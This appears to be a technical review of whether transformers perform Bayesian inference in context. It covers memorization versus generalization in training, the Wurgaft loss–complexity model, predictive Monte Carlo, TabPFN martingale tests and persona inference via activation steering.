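When real words appeared in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog", the MultiBERTs also came to rely more on the word and less on its position, but more slowly. A familiar word's usual part of speech is normally right, so this change is not necessarily a defect. The random vectors may also have become harder to process simply because they resembled the vectors of trained words less and less. Recognizing a part of speech is a much narrower ability than learning a new task from examples.

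*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) directly tested larger models, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo-2, at eleven checkpoints spanning up to about four trillion training tokens. When a label appeared twice in the prompt, both models copied it correctly at every checkpoint. This is good evidence against a complete collapse of in-context learning, but copying a repeated label is about its simplest form. The smaller model never mastered a harder task, retrieving the label for a particular class.

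Memorizing a specific fact can weaken a model's use of the prompt for that fact. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where certain people live, then asking again with a different city stated in the prompt. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorized city. The experiment shows that memorized facts can conflict with the prompt in a real language model, but not that ordinary pretraining causes this, because the fine-tuning was a small, deliberate change made after pretraining.

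The paper's theory suggests why models are unlikely to lose in-context learning altogether. For each kind of input, the network comes to rely on either the prompt or what it has memorized, whichever produces fewer errors. In synthetic experiments, it stopped using the prompt sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and with noisy enough inputs it never stopped. A language model constantly receives names, code and documents that it could not have memorized, and for these the prompt remains the better source.

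Long pretraining can also make language models forget more when developers later fine-tune them, according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). This is a change in how the weights respond to further training, and it doesn't show that the models have become worse at using their prompts.

### How a single checkpoint can mislead

Whether a transformer appears Bayesian in sense (b) can depend on when in training it is tested. In the experiments of Carroll and colleagues, a network trained on 64 regression tasks is close to ridge regression partway through training and close to the memorizing predictor at the end. A researcher who tested only this network would conclude that transformers ignore their actual training prior if the test came partway through, and that they follow it if the test came at the end, even though the architecture and data are the same.

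The reverse mistake is also possible. At its turning point, the network trained on 64 tasks looks much like one trained on 512 tasks, which will stay near ridge regression for the rest of the run, so researchers can tell the two apart only by testing later checkpoints.

Tests of coherence, sense (a), can also depend on the moment. Suppose a network is halfway between two Bayesian coin forecasters, one with a uniform prior and one certain that the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. After 15 heads in 50 flips, their forecasts are 0.308 and 0.200, and the network predicts the average, 0.2538. If it makes up one more flip from that forecast and again averages the two forecasters equally, its expected next forecast is

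$$0.2538 \times 0.2604 + 0.7462 \times 0.2509 \approx 0.2533.$$

The network's forecast drifts, though only by about 0.0005 per flip. This violates the martingale property, which both forecasters satisfy. A Bayesian unsure which forecaster to trust would shift weight toward the one that had predicted the flips better, and their forecast would not drift. A checkpoint from the middle of a transition can therefore fail a test that earlier and later checkpoints pass.

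Real language models also change how they answer the same kind of prompt during training. When every label in the prompt appeared only once, the smaller OLMo-2 model answered with a label on 60% of prompts after 315 billion training tokens, but on only 13% after 839 billion. Researchers could see this change because OLMo-2's developers published intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can test only the released versions of most commercial models, so they can't tell whether a deviation from Bayes' rule was there throughout training or appeared near the end.

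## Which prior a trained transformer uses, and why it changes

Above the task-diversity threshold, transformers predict as if any task from the normal distribution could come up, although they were trained on only a fixed list of tasks. Raventós and colleagues call such a network non-Bayesian with respect to its training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the generalizing predictor is as Bayesian as the memorizing one but has a broader prior. Their formula for when training leads to each prior accounts for both the threshold and transience.

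### Fifty coins in a bag

A statistician who had measured the biases of fifty coins from one mint would treat them as a sample and predict the next coin's bias from a broad prior, as ridge regression does. She wouldn't assume that it must exactly match one of the fifty. The regression tasks are also a sample, because the experimenters drew them from a normal distribution.

Now suppose she draws coins from a bag, replacing each one, and after 100,000 draws has seen only the same fifty biases. She should conclude that the bag holds fifty coins. A transformer in training is in this second situation. Just above the threshold, each task had appeared in thousands of training sequences, and no other task had appeared.

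Raventós and colleagues are therefore right about sense (b), optimality for the actual training distribution, and Wurgaft and colleagues agree that the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. Their point that ridge regression follows from a prior of its own concerns sense (a), coherence. Their explanation of why a network adopts that prior is a claim in sense (c), a Bayesian model fitted to behavior. The approach comes from rational analysis in cognitive science, which explains behavior as the best response to an environment, given the learner's limitations. Here the limitations are slow learning from data and a bias toward simple solutions.

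### Loss against complexity

In this account, a network's forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts of the two predictors:

$$q(z \mid \text{prompt}) = w\,q_{\text{mem}}(z \mid \text{prompt}) + (1-w)\,q_{\text{gen}}(z \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Here *z* is the next observation. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the number of training steps *N* and the number of training tasks *M*. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two predictors as competing hypotheses about the training data, and *w* as the posterior probability of the memorizing one. The posterior log odds, η = log(*w*/(1−*w*)), equal the prior log odds plus the evidence from training.

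The prior favors simpler predictors. A predictor's complexity *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and its prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. The exponent β is included because short programs are not always easy for a transformer to learn. The memorizing program must contain a table of the training tasks, so it gets longer as *M* grows.

For an ideal Bayesian, the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*, since every training example would count in full. Neural networks learn more slowly than that. Their loss typically falls along a power law,

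$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where *A* is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. Adding up $A/n^\alpha$ over all steps gives a total roughly proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which Wurgaft and colleagues use as the effective amount of training. The log odds become

$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - C(M), \qquad C(M) = \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

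Δ*L*(*M*) is the average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training sequences minus that of the memorizing predictor. *C*(*M*) is the complexity penalty on memorizing, and γ converts training steps into evidence.

The derivation is imprecise where it defines γ as *A* divided by a predictor's own average loss. If each predictor had its own γ, the losses would cancel and the evidence would be the same for both. The formula works only if both predictors share one γ, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis about training than as a consequence of Bayes' rule.

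More training tasks make the table longer, which raises *C*. They also fill the space of tasks more densely, which brings the two predictors' losses closer together and lowers Δ*L*. Both changes delay memorization. The predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which happens at the time of transience,

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so quadrupling the ratio of complexity to loss advantage means sixteen times as much training. The table shows this for γ = 1 and two invented sets of tasks, a smaller one with Δ*L* = 0.01 and *C* = 10 and a larger one with Δ*L* = 0.005 and *C* = 20.

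| Training steps | Weight on memorizing, smaller set | Weight on memorizing, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.7% | Below 0.001% |
| 1 million | 50% | Below 0.001% |
| 4 million | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 16 million | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 25 million | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

Each column shows transience, because the network generalizes at first and memorizes later. The row for 4 million steps shows a task-diversity threshold, because the network trained on the smaller set of tasks memorizes while the one trained on the larger set generalizes. With longer training, the threshold moves to a larger number of tasks.

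Carroll and colleagues' theory has a similar trade-off, but it counts the evidence in full, and its penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. The newer formula discounts the evidence heavily. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, a million training steps count as a thousand. The statistician with the bag of coins would be seriously wrong to discount her draws this way, so "Bayesian" here describes the form of the model more than the quality of the learning.

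### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on urns, linear regression and a classification task, with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks. For each combination of network width, prompt length and task dimension, they trained 11 networks and recorded their predictions throughout training. They then mapped how behavior varied with training steps and number of tasks for each combination, making 72 maps in all.

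They fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the conditions on a map and held out the other 20% to check the fit. They measured the losses by running the two predictors on the training sequences. To estimate complexity, they compressed each predictor's code and data with four standard compression programs and used the size of the smallest file. With only three fitted parameters per map, the fit is far more constrained than the weighted averages that Park and colleagues used for Markov chains. Fitting a separate weight for every condition would take over 900 numbers for many of these maps.

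They also measured each network's position between the two predictors directly, by its relative distance

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(\frac{d(q, q_{\text{gen}}) - d(q, q_{\text{mem}})}{d(q_{\text{gen}}, q_{\text{mem}})} + 1\right),$$

where *d* is a measure of how far apart two predictors' forecasts are. The value is 0 for the generalizing predictor and 1 for the memorizing one.

| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of *w* with relative distance |
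|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

These results strongly support sense (c), particularly those in the last column, since Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the formula to the relative distances. All three parameters were necessary. Without β, the formula penalized complexity too heavily, and without α, it predicted memorization much too early.

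The fits are weaker evidence that the formula works in new situations, because the 20% of conditions kept for checking lay on the same map as the fitted ones, and each map had its own parameter values. For example, wider networks memorized more, and the formula matched this with a smaller β, but that β came from fitting networks that had already been trained. Predicting how a wider network will behave before training it would require a rule for β. Wurgaft and colleagues observed that β falls roughly exponentially with width, which is only a first step toward such a rule.

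The formula also doesn't cover the beginning of training, when it gives almost all the weight to the generalizing predictor. That would mean an untrained network generalizes perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore excluded the early phase, using a cutoff based on how well any average of the two predictors could match the network.

### Closer to both predictors at once

Raventós and colleagues claim that more training above the threshold brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this false because they found that networks kept drifting toward the memorizing predictor even at high task diversity.

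Both measurements can be correct. Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart, and a network is 0.30 from the generalizing predictor and 0.90 from the memorizing one. Later in training, the distances are 0.25 and 0.80. The network has moved closer to the generalizing predictor, ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues reported. But its distance to the memorizing predictor has fallen by more, so its relative distance has risen from 0.20 to 0.225. This can happen because a partly trained network makes errors that neither predictor makes, and those errors shrink with training.

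Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks, where the networks generalized well for all 100,000 training steps. They expect such networks would eventually start moving away from ridge regression too. If so, the threshold is the number of tasks a network can memorize in the time available, and no number of tasks would guarantee generalization forever. The difference could be small in practice, since *N*\* grows without limit as the loss advantage approaches zero.

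It is unclear what happens at much higher task diversity. In the small networks that Raventós and colleagues trained for two million steps, the threshold was well above 512 tasks. Above it, the learning curves were very similar to that of a network given a new task in every sequence. That network had no finite list of tasks to memorize, so a strong drift toward memorization in the others should have separated the curves. A slow drift might not have been visible because the learning rate was shrinking.

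Some of the results from Wurgaft and colleagues also contradict their theory. According to the formula, the weight on memorizing should rise to 1 whenever memorizing has the lower loss. With a constant learning rate, the networks' relative distance often leveled off earlier. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to the predicted curve, but in regression this worked with a warmup of 500 steps and failed with one of 5,000, a difference the formula doesn't explain.

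### Could any result refute the account?

By de Finetti's theorem, if a predictor ignores order at every length, some prior reproduces its forecasts. So if a network matches neither the memorizing predictor nor ridge regression, a defender can still say that it has a different prior. Without further restrictions, the claim that a network is Bayesian under *some* prior amounts to sense (a), and only the coherence tests can refute it.

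A claim that names a particular prior is easier to refute than one that doesn't. For example, Raventós and colleagues tested the idea that networks store blurred copies of their training tasks, as an alternative to ridge regression. They found that it did not match the networks' predictions even with the most favorable amount of blur.

The loss–complexity formula also yields three testable predictions. First, a network should never move from memorizing back to generalizing, because the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss and so η can only rise during training. Second, the change should be fastest where the two weights are equal. Third, the time of transience should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed the second and third predictions on urns. To observe transience at high diversity, they had to train for 2 million steps with 256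 urns and 10 million with 512, and in both cases it came later than the formula predicted.

This is compatible with the slower growth that Raventós and colleagues found, where the turning point in training rose only as $M^{0.47}$, because they measured when a network was closest to ridge regression, while *N*\* is when it is halfway to the memorizing predictor. The formula has no turning point, since a network that was exactly a weighted average would start moving away from ridge regression at the first step. The turning point must therefore depend on the early learning that the formula leaves out.

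Other results are harder to accommodate:

- In classification with 16-dimensional items, compressed file size was a poor measure of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in three conditions to get a good fit. An adjustment made after seeing the data weakens the test.
- When Singh and colleagues penalized large weights in their image classifier, in-context learning lasted and in-weights learning faded, the reverse of the predicted order. The formula has no separate term for such a penalty.
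- Turnbull and Simon delayed memorization by changing the distribution of 256 tasks without changing their number. The formula could explain this only if the change had lowered the loss advantage or raised the complexity penalty by enough.

The weight *w* in the average depends on training but not on the prompt, whereas a Bayesian would update it as the prompt provided evidence. The network halfway between two coin forecasters has the same problem.

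In the earlier example, the two training tasks are *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, where *w* is the regression coefficient. Suppose the prompt has ten examples, each with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.2. The memorizing estimate of *w* is 1.00 and the generalizing estimate is 0.195. Averaging them with fixed equal weights gives 0.60. A full Bayesian who started with equal weights would find that the ten examples favor the generalizing predictor by about 110,000 to 1, and would estimate 0.195.

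The two methods are much harder to tell apart on a prompt from a training task. After ten examples with *y* = 1, fixed weights give 0.988 and updated weights give 0.996. Wurgaft and colleagues mainly analyzed sequences from training tasks, so their close fit provides little evidence about whether networks update the weights. The Markov chain experiments of Park and colleagues support fixed weights, since weights fitted on the training chains also predicted how the networks performed on new chains. If this holds generally, a network between the two regimes does not satisfy sense (a).

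### Reading the prior from rollouts

Instead of looking for a prior that fits, a researcher can measure the one that a network's forecasts imply. Aswadi and colleagues did this in July 2026 with predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics. It needs only the ability to generate text or data from the network. Each sample takes two steps:

1. The network extends the prompt with its own samples until the sequence is long.
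2. The researcher estimates the latent task from the completed sequence, as if all of it were real data. For coin flips, the estimate is the share of heads.

Repeating the rollout many times gives a distribution of estimates of the coin's hidden bias. This distribution is the network's implied prior if the prompt is empty, and its implied posterior if the prompt contains observed data. The method works because, in an exchangeable sequence of coin flips, the share of heads in an infinitely long rollout equals the hidden bias.

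Real rollouts are finite, but for coins this reduces accuracy only slightly. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the exact posterior under a uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.064. If an exact Bayesian forecaster extended these 32 flips by 450, the length that Aswadi and colleagues used, its estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.062 across rollouts.

Predictive Monte Carlo also provides a test of sense (a) that works for any prior. If a researcher takes the prior estimated from the empty prompt and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the data in another prompt, the result should match the posterior estimated from that prompt. Every exchangeable predictor passes, so a clear failure would be evidence against sense (a). The coin network passed on the prompts that Aswadi and colleagues compared.

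### Why matching predictions are not enough

Most regression experiments compare a network's average prediction with a known Bayesian predictor's. Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which this comparison can't distinguish two very different posteriors. A regression task has two coefficients and one observation, a target of 1 for the inputs (1, 1), so the coefficients should add up to about 1. Under a normal prior, the likeliest explanation is that both are near 0.5. Under a "spike-and-slab" prior, each coefficient is probably close to zero but might be large, so it is more plausible that one is near 1 and the other near 0.

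The posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, because under the second prior either coefficient is equally likely to be the large one. For new inputs (1, −1), the target is the difference between the coefficients, and its mean is 0 under both posteriors. But the target is probably near 0 under the normal prior and probably near 1 or −1 under the other. Squared error depends only on the mean, so it scores the two forecasts the same.

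Comparing full forecasts would reveal the difference here, but not for a coin, because the forecast probability of heads on the next flip is the average bias under the posterior. Under a uniform prior, 3 heads in 11 flips and 15 heads in 50 both give a probability of 4/13, as before, but the probability that the next two flips are both heads is 0.110 in the first case and 0.099 in the second.

This is consistent with the result that an exchangeable predictor's forecasts determine its prior, because that result requires the forecasts after every possible sequence, and a comparison on a set of short prompts covers very few of them. Predictive Monte Carlo also uses only forecasts, but it collects them over hundreds of steps beyond the prompt, where different posteriors lead to different continuations.

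### Threshold and transience in the implied posterior

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of task, training a separate network for each number of tasks.

| | Urns | Linear regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent task | Shares of 12 colors | 8 coefficients | Transitions among 10 states |
| Estimate from a rollout | Color frequencies | Ordinary regression | Smoothed transition frequencies |
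| Prompt length | 16 balls | 8 pairs | 8 states |
| Added by the network | 239 balls | 56 pairs | 400 states |
| Rollouts per prompt | 100 | 100 | 128 |
| Tasks in the transience test | 32 | 32 | 8 |

With only 4 or 8 training tasks, the implied priors matched the training list. In all three families, the implied posterior shifted toward the generalizing posterior as the number of tasks increased. All three also showed transience, in which the implied posterior for an intermediate number of tasks first approached the generalizing one during training and later turned toward the memorizing one. So the threshold and transience are not artifacts of comparing average predictions.

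When the implied distribution matches a known one, this is evidence that both the network and the method work, since an error in either would normally prevent the match. The match was worst for Markov chains. A chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities, and the network had only about 100,000 weights, roughly as many as the urn network used for 11. The reference posterior also ignored the information in the first state, a noticeable omission in a prompt of only eight states.

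With 8 training tasks, the transformer's predictions on unfamiliar regression prompts matched neither posterior, and this remains unexplained. For urns and Markov chains, the results on unfamiliar prompts were similar to those on familiar ones. One possibly relevant difference is that any training urn could have produced any short sequence of colors, even if with low probability, while the nearest of 8 random regression vectors is typically more than 2.5 units from a new one. That vector's errors on the examples are therefore about five times as large as the noise. Such prompts practically never occur in training, so the training loss barely constrains what the network does with them.

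The experiments also don't show whether networks between the two regimes update the weights they give the two predictors. If a network updated them as a full Bayesian would, each rollout would settle on either a task from the training list or a new one. With fixed weights, both predictors would keep contributing throughout a rollout. The reported distances to the two pure posteriors don't distinguish these cases, but the individual samples might.

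### TabPFN and the limits of current tests

Predictive Monte Carlo does not require exact exchangeability or the martingale property if the forecasts within each rollout converge. Researchers have tested whether TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, meets several conditions that guarantee convergence.

A user gives TabPFN a table in which some rows have known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of the other rows without retraining. Its developers trained it on a wide variety of synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian prediction. They also designed it so that the order of the rows doesn't affect its predictions, which means it can't fail a shuffling test. Its training and design make it a better candidate for Bayesian behavior than a language model.

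It can still fail a martingale test, as the squared-odds forecaster does. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) report that earlier tests by Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer found violations. They then examined a weaker condition, which requires the expected drift at each step to stay below a bound that shrinks to zero. TabPFN seemed to violate this condition too, though they call the deviations subtle and their visual inspection preliminary.

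Another condition requires the sizes of the expected drifts to have a finite sum. Tests of this condition on TabPFN were inconclusive because random variation between the simulated continuations overwhelmed the signal (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*). In a rough calculation, one new row after the first 1,000 might typically change a forecast by about 0.001. An average over a million simulated rows would then have a random error of about one millionth, which could hide a drift of that size. The test has to measure drifts like this at many steps.

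Fortini and colleagues therefore proposed weaker requirements, under which drifts in opposite directions can cancel. If the drifts are 1/*n* in size and alternate between up and down, their sizes add up to infinity, but the forecast still settles. They haven't tested these requirements on TabPFN, where the same noise would get in the way. They did test them on two small transformers trained on coin flips, one for 600 steps and one for 50,000. With only two possible outcomes and no input columns, the expected drift can be calculated exactly:

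$$\text{drift} = g\,g_{\text{heads}} + (1-g)\,g_{\text{tails}} - g,$$

where *g* is the current forecast of heads and the other two are the forecasts after one more head or tail. Both networks were consistent with the weaker requirements and failed a stricter one that doesn't allow cancellation. The network with less training also showed some remaining bias in its drift.

In practice, TabPFN's violations may not matter much. Ng and colleagues generated rollouts from it, taking the inputs for new rows at random from existing rows, and the estimates generally stabilized as the rollouts grew longer. Their 95% intervals contained the correct value close to 95% of the time. Fortini and colleagues avoided rollouts altogether and estimated the posterior's width from how much the forecasts had moved as the real data came in. For a forecast $g_k$ made after *k* observations, the estimated variance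 is

$$\frac{V_n}{n}, \qquad V_n = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2\,(g_k - g_{k-1})^2.$$

For a coin and a uniform prior, the *k*-th flip changes the forecast by the difference between the outcome and the previous forecast, divided by *k* + 2. Multiplying by *k* roughly undoes that division, so $V_n$ comes close to θ(1−θ), and the estimated variance comes close to the correct value, θ(1−θ)/*n*. On simulated tables with count data, the resulting 95% bands around TabPFN's forecasts contained the correct probability 87% of the time with 200 rows and 98% with 1,000.

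Good coverage shows that the intervals are useful, but it doesn't test whether the inference is Bayesian. Intervals that are too wide also contain the truth often enough, and a Bayesian with a poor prior can have bad coverage. TabPFN is more informative as a reference point for the tests of language models, because its developers trained it specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction and it still violates the martingale property. A violation alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is slightly or badly wrong.

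No one knows whether predictive Monte Carlo works on language models. Checking its requirements is a problem, and so is its second step, which needs a formula to recover the latent task from a finished rollout. Counting heads works for a coin, but there is no comparable formula for a character that emerges over a long conversation. Aswadi and colleagues suggest starting with small transformers trained on a known mixture of behavioral personas, so researchers could track the implied posterior over personas before, during and after exposure to adversarial examples.

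## Tests of Bayesian persona inference in context

Researchers who study personas have no formula for recovering a character from a rollout, so they use narrower measures, such as yes-or-no answers to a personality questionnaire or the position of a network's internal state.

The persona takes the place of the coin's bias as the latent task. Suppose a prompt contains one speaker's answers to a questionnaire. The speaker is either a reckless character, who says yes to "I enjoy taking risks" 80% of the time, or a cautious one, who says yes 20% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a yes raises the probability of the reckless character to 0.8. The forecast that the speaker will say yes to a similar statement is then

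$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

An experimenter who sees only answers observes the 0.68 and has to infer the 0.8.

### A prior, a steering term and an evidence term

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the answers of real language models. In the version of their paper revised in March 2026, the log odds of a persona *c* against its complement *c*′ (any behavior that doesn't fit *c*) are

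$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The prior log odds are *b*, and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and α set the weight of the evidence and how quickly its growth slows. The middle term describes activation steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector with strength *m* to the network's internal activations while it processes the prompt. The vector for a persona is the average of the activations for answers that fit it minus the average for answers that don't. If the log odds are linear in the activations, adding this vector shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, as a different prior would.

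The questions came from five sets of 1,000 statements. Three describe psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two describe moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt held up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as the persona would, followed by a new question. The persona's answer is no for half of the statements, so a general bias toward yes doesn't improve accuracy. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each persona, the experiments combined 25 prompt lengths with 33 steering strengths and used 100 random sets of examples per combination.

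The probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated. Steering toward the persona moved the curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples to reach the same probability, and steering away moved it to the right. The effects of examples and steering added up in log odds, but only for moderate steering. At high steering strengths, the answers approached an even split between yes and no, however many examples the prompt contained.

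On held-out data, the fitted probabilities correlated with the real ones at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. For traits that the models express readily anyway, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

"Held-out" here means steering strengths left out of the fit. The persona and the prompt lengths were the same, and most of the new strengths lay between fitted ones. A high correlation is also fairly easy to reach when many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place will match those. The tipping point, where the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, is harder to predict. The correlations for it were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The fit can't predict how a model will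 respond to a new persona, because each persona needs its own constants.

### The hundredth example

Bigelow and colleagues start with a likelihood in which every answer that doesn't fit a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log probability by a fixed amount, and from it they derive the linear growth expected of independent examples. They then multiply the result by $N^{-\alpha}$, the discount that Wurgaft and colleagues apply to training steps, because a language model's loss also falls as a power law in prompt length.

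Setting the log odds to zero gives the tipping point,

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With prior log odds of −6 and an evidence weight of 0.5, the tipping point is 12 examples if evidence grows linearly, and about 35 if the exponent 1−α is 0.7. With the same exponent, steering that adds 3 to the log odds lowers the tipping point to about 13. These numbers are illustrative, not fitted, and the table shows the persona probabilities they imply.

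| Examples | Linear growth | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.7, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.157 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.041 | 0.462 |
| 35 | Above 0.999 | 0.506 | 0.954 |
| 128 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |

With the exponent at 0.7, the first example adds 0.5 to the log odds and the hundredth adds about 0.09.

The power law is an odd assumption for a Bayesian forecaster with two fixed hypotheses. If one hypothesis is correct, the forecaster's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most the negative logarithm of the prior probability assigned to it. In this example, the limit is about 6 nats, however long the prompt is. Under a power law with α below 1, the total excess grows without limit.

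### Correlated examples or discounted ones

One explanation compatible with Bayesian inference is redundancy, since a statement that nearly paraphrases an earlier one adds little information about the speaker. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to language models that learn a graph's structure from their prompt, and attributes the exponent to correlated observations.

For the persona data, simple correlation gives the wrong shape. The examples were random draws, so a pair of neighbors should be no more alike than a distant pair. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then *N* examples are worth

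$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which levels off at 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.10 matches the illustrative curve at 12 examples, where both count as about 5.7. At 128 examples the correlated ones are worth about 9, while the curve gives 30.

The alternative is that the model gives later examples less weight than Bayes' rule requires. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses the same form for human judgments, counting *t* observations as $t^{\gamma}$, and treats an exponent below 1 as a distortion of the Bayesian benchmark. The simplest kinds of underweighting don't produce such an exponent either. Fractional posteriors discount every example equally, so the evidence still grows linearly, while for the forgetful coin forecaster it soon stops growing.

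But an exact Bayesian can also show diminishing returns, even with independent examples and no discount, if the complement *c*′ contains many characters. Suppose 99% of its weight is initially on characters against whom each example adds 1 unit of evidence, and 1% is on a character so similar to the persona that each example adds only 0.1. The total evidence against *c*′ is then 4.4 units after 5 examples, 5.6 after 10 and 6.6 after 20. Growth slows because the early examples mostly rule out the dissimilar characters, and the remaining one is hard to distinguish from the persona. A bend in the curve within 128 examples is therefore not enough to reject sense (a), coherence.

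Every example in these prompts fitted the persona, so reordering them can't show whether later ones count for less. A more informative prompt would contain ten answers that fit the persona and ten that are equally strong evidence against it. If an example's weight depends on its position as in the illustrative curve, the log odds shift by about +0.9 when the fitting answers come first and by −0.9 when they come last. The order makes no difference to an exact Bayesian who treats the answers as independent draws from one speaker.

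### Why two hypotheses can't produce a slow climb

A separate problem is that Bigelow and colleagues equate the probability that the model gives the persona's answer (behavior) with the probability it assigns to the persona (belief). In the questionnaire example, the first was 0.68 and the second 0.8. The two are equal only if the persona always gives that answer and the alternative never does, in which case a single example would settle whether the persona applies.

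Suppose instead that the persona gives the fitting answer 95% of the time and the persona's complement gives it 5% of the time. Each example then adds log 19, or about 2.9, so just over two examples offset prior log odds of −6. For an example to add only 0.5, the two rates would have to be about 62% and 38%, and the model could then never give the fitting answer more than 62% of the time. A gradual climb requires each answer to be weak evidence for the persona, but a climb from near 0 to near 1 requires each answer to reveal the persona almost perfectly. A much lower prior would delay the climb without making it gradual.

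Averaging could hide the conflict, because the fitted values are means over random sets of examples. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages better than raw data. If the language model switched personas abruptly, but at different prompt lengths for different sets of examples, the mean would still rise smoothly. A richer set of hypotheses might also produce gradual curves.

The fit is strong evidence for sense (c), because four constants describe hundreds of conditions. It doesn't establish sense (a), because the fitted equation isn't the posterior of a Bayesian choosing between *c* and *c*′. Sense (b), optimality for the training distribution, can't be tested here, because nobody knows how often each persona occurs in the training text.

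### Persona beliefs in hidden states

If a network keeps something like a posterior over personas, it might be visible in the activations. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, first looked for one where the right answer is known. They trained small transformers on three dice, three regression tasks or three Markov chains. A task vector, as they define it, is the average hidden state (the activations at one layer) after long sequences from one task, minus the average over all tasks. They then described the hidden state after *t* tokens as

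$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task *k*, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the latest token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to one.

These weights closely tracked the exact posterior as the sequences got longer. They also affected the output. When Yan and colleagues overwrote them with random weights, the predictions moved toward the mixture of tasks those weights specified, with the divergence falling from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Both the network's internals and its predictions therefore provide good evidence for sense (b) on familiar tasks.

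Networks trained on many more tasks could also learn new ones, using directions almost at right angles to the task vectors. In the Markov network, suppressing the task-vector part of the hidden state removed all in-context learning on the common training tasks but only 13% of it on new tasks. Suppressing the other directions removed 2% of it on the common tasks and almost all of it on new ones. If language models work similarly, a character unlike any in training may not be represented as a mixture of known personas.

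For the persona test, Yan and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B a list of statements by one persona, followed by "Another statement about myself:". They built vectors for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness, and expressed the hidden state at the end of the prompt as a weighted combination of the three. The table shows the results for psychopathy.

| Statements | Weight on psychopathy | Variation explained by the three vectors |
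|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

The design largely fixes both ends of this path. With no statements, the prompts for all three personas are identical, so each weight has to be one third. The vectors came from prompts with 128 statements, so another prompt of that length from the same persona should be close to that persona's vector.

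Only the middle of the path is informative, and the weights move much too slowly there for a posterior. Sixteen statements such as "I don't really care what others think about me" should separate psychopathy from agreeableness almost completely, yet the weight is 0.60. If the weights are treated as a posterior, the evidence grew 2.4-fold between 4 and 64 statements, instead of the 16-fold expected if the statements were independent. The three vectors also explain little of the hidden state until the prompt is long.

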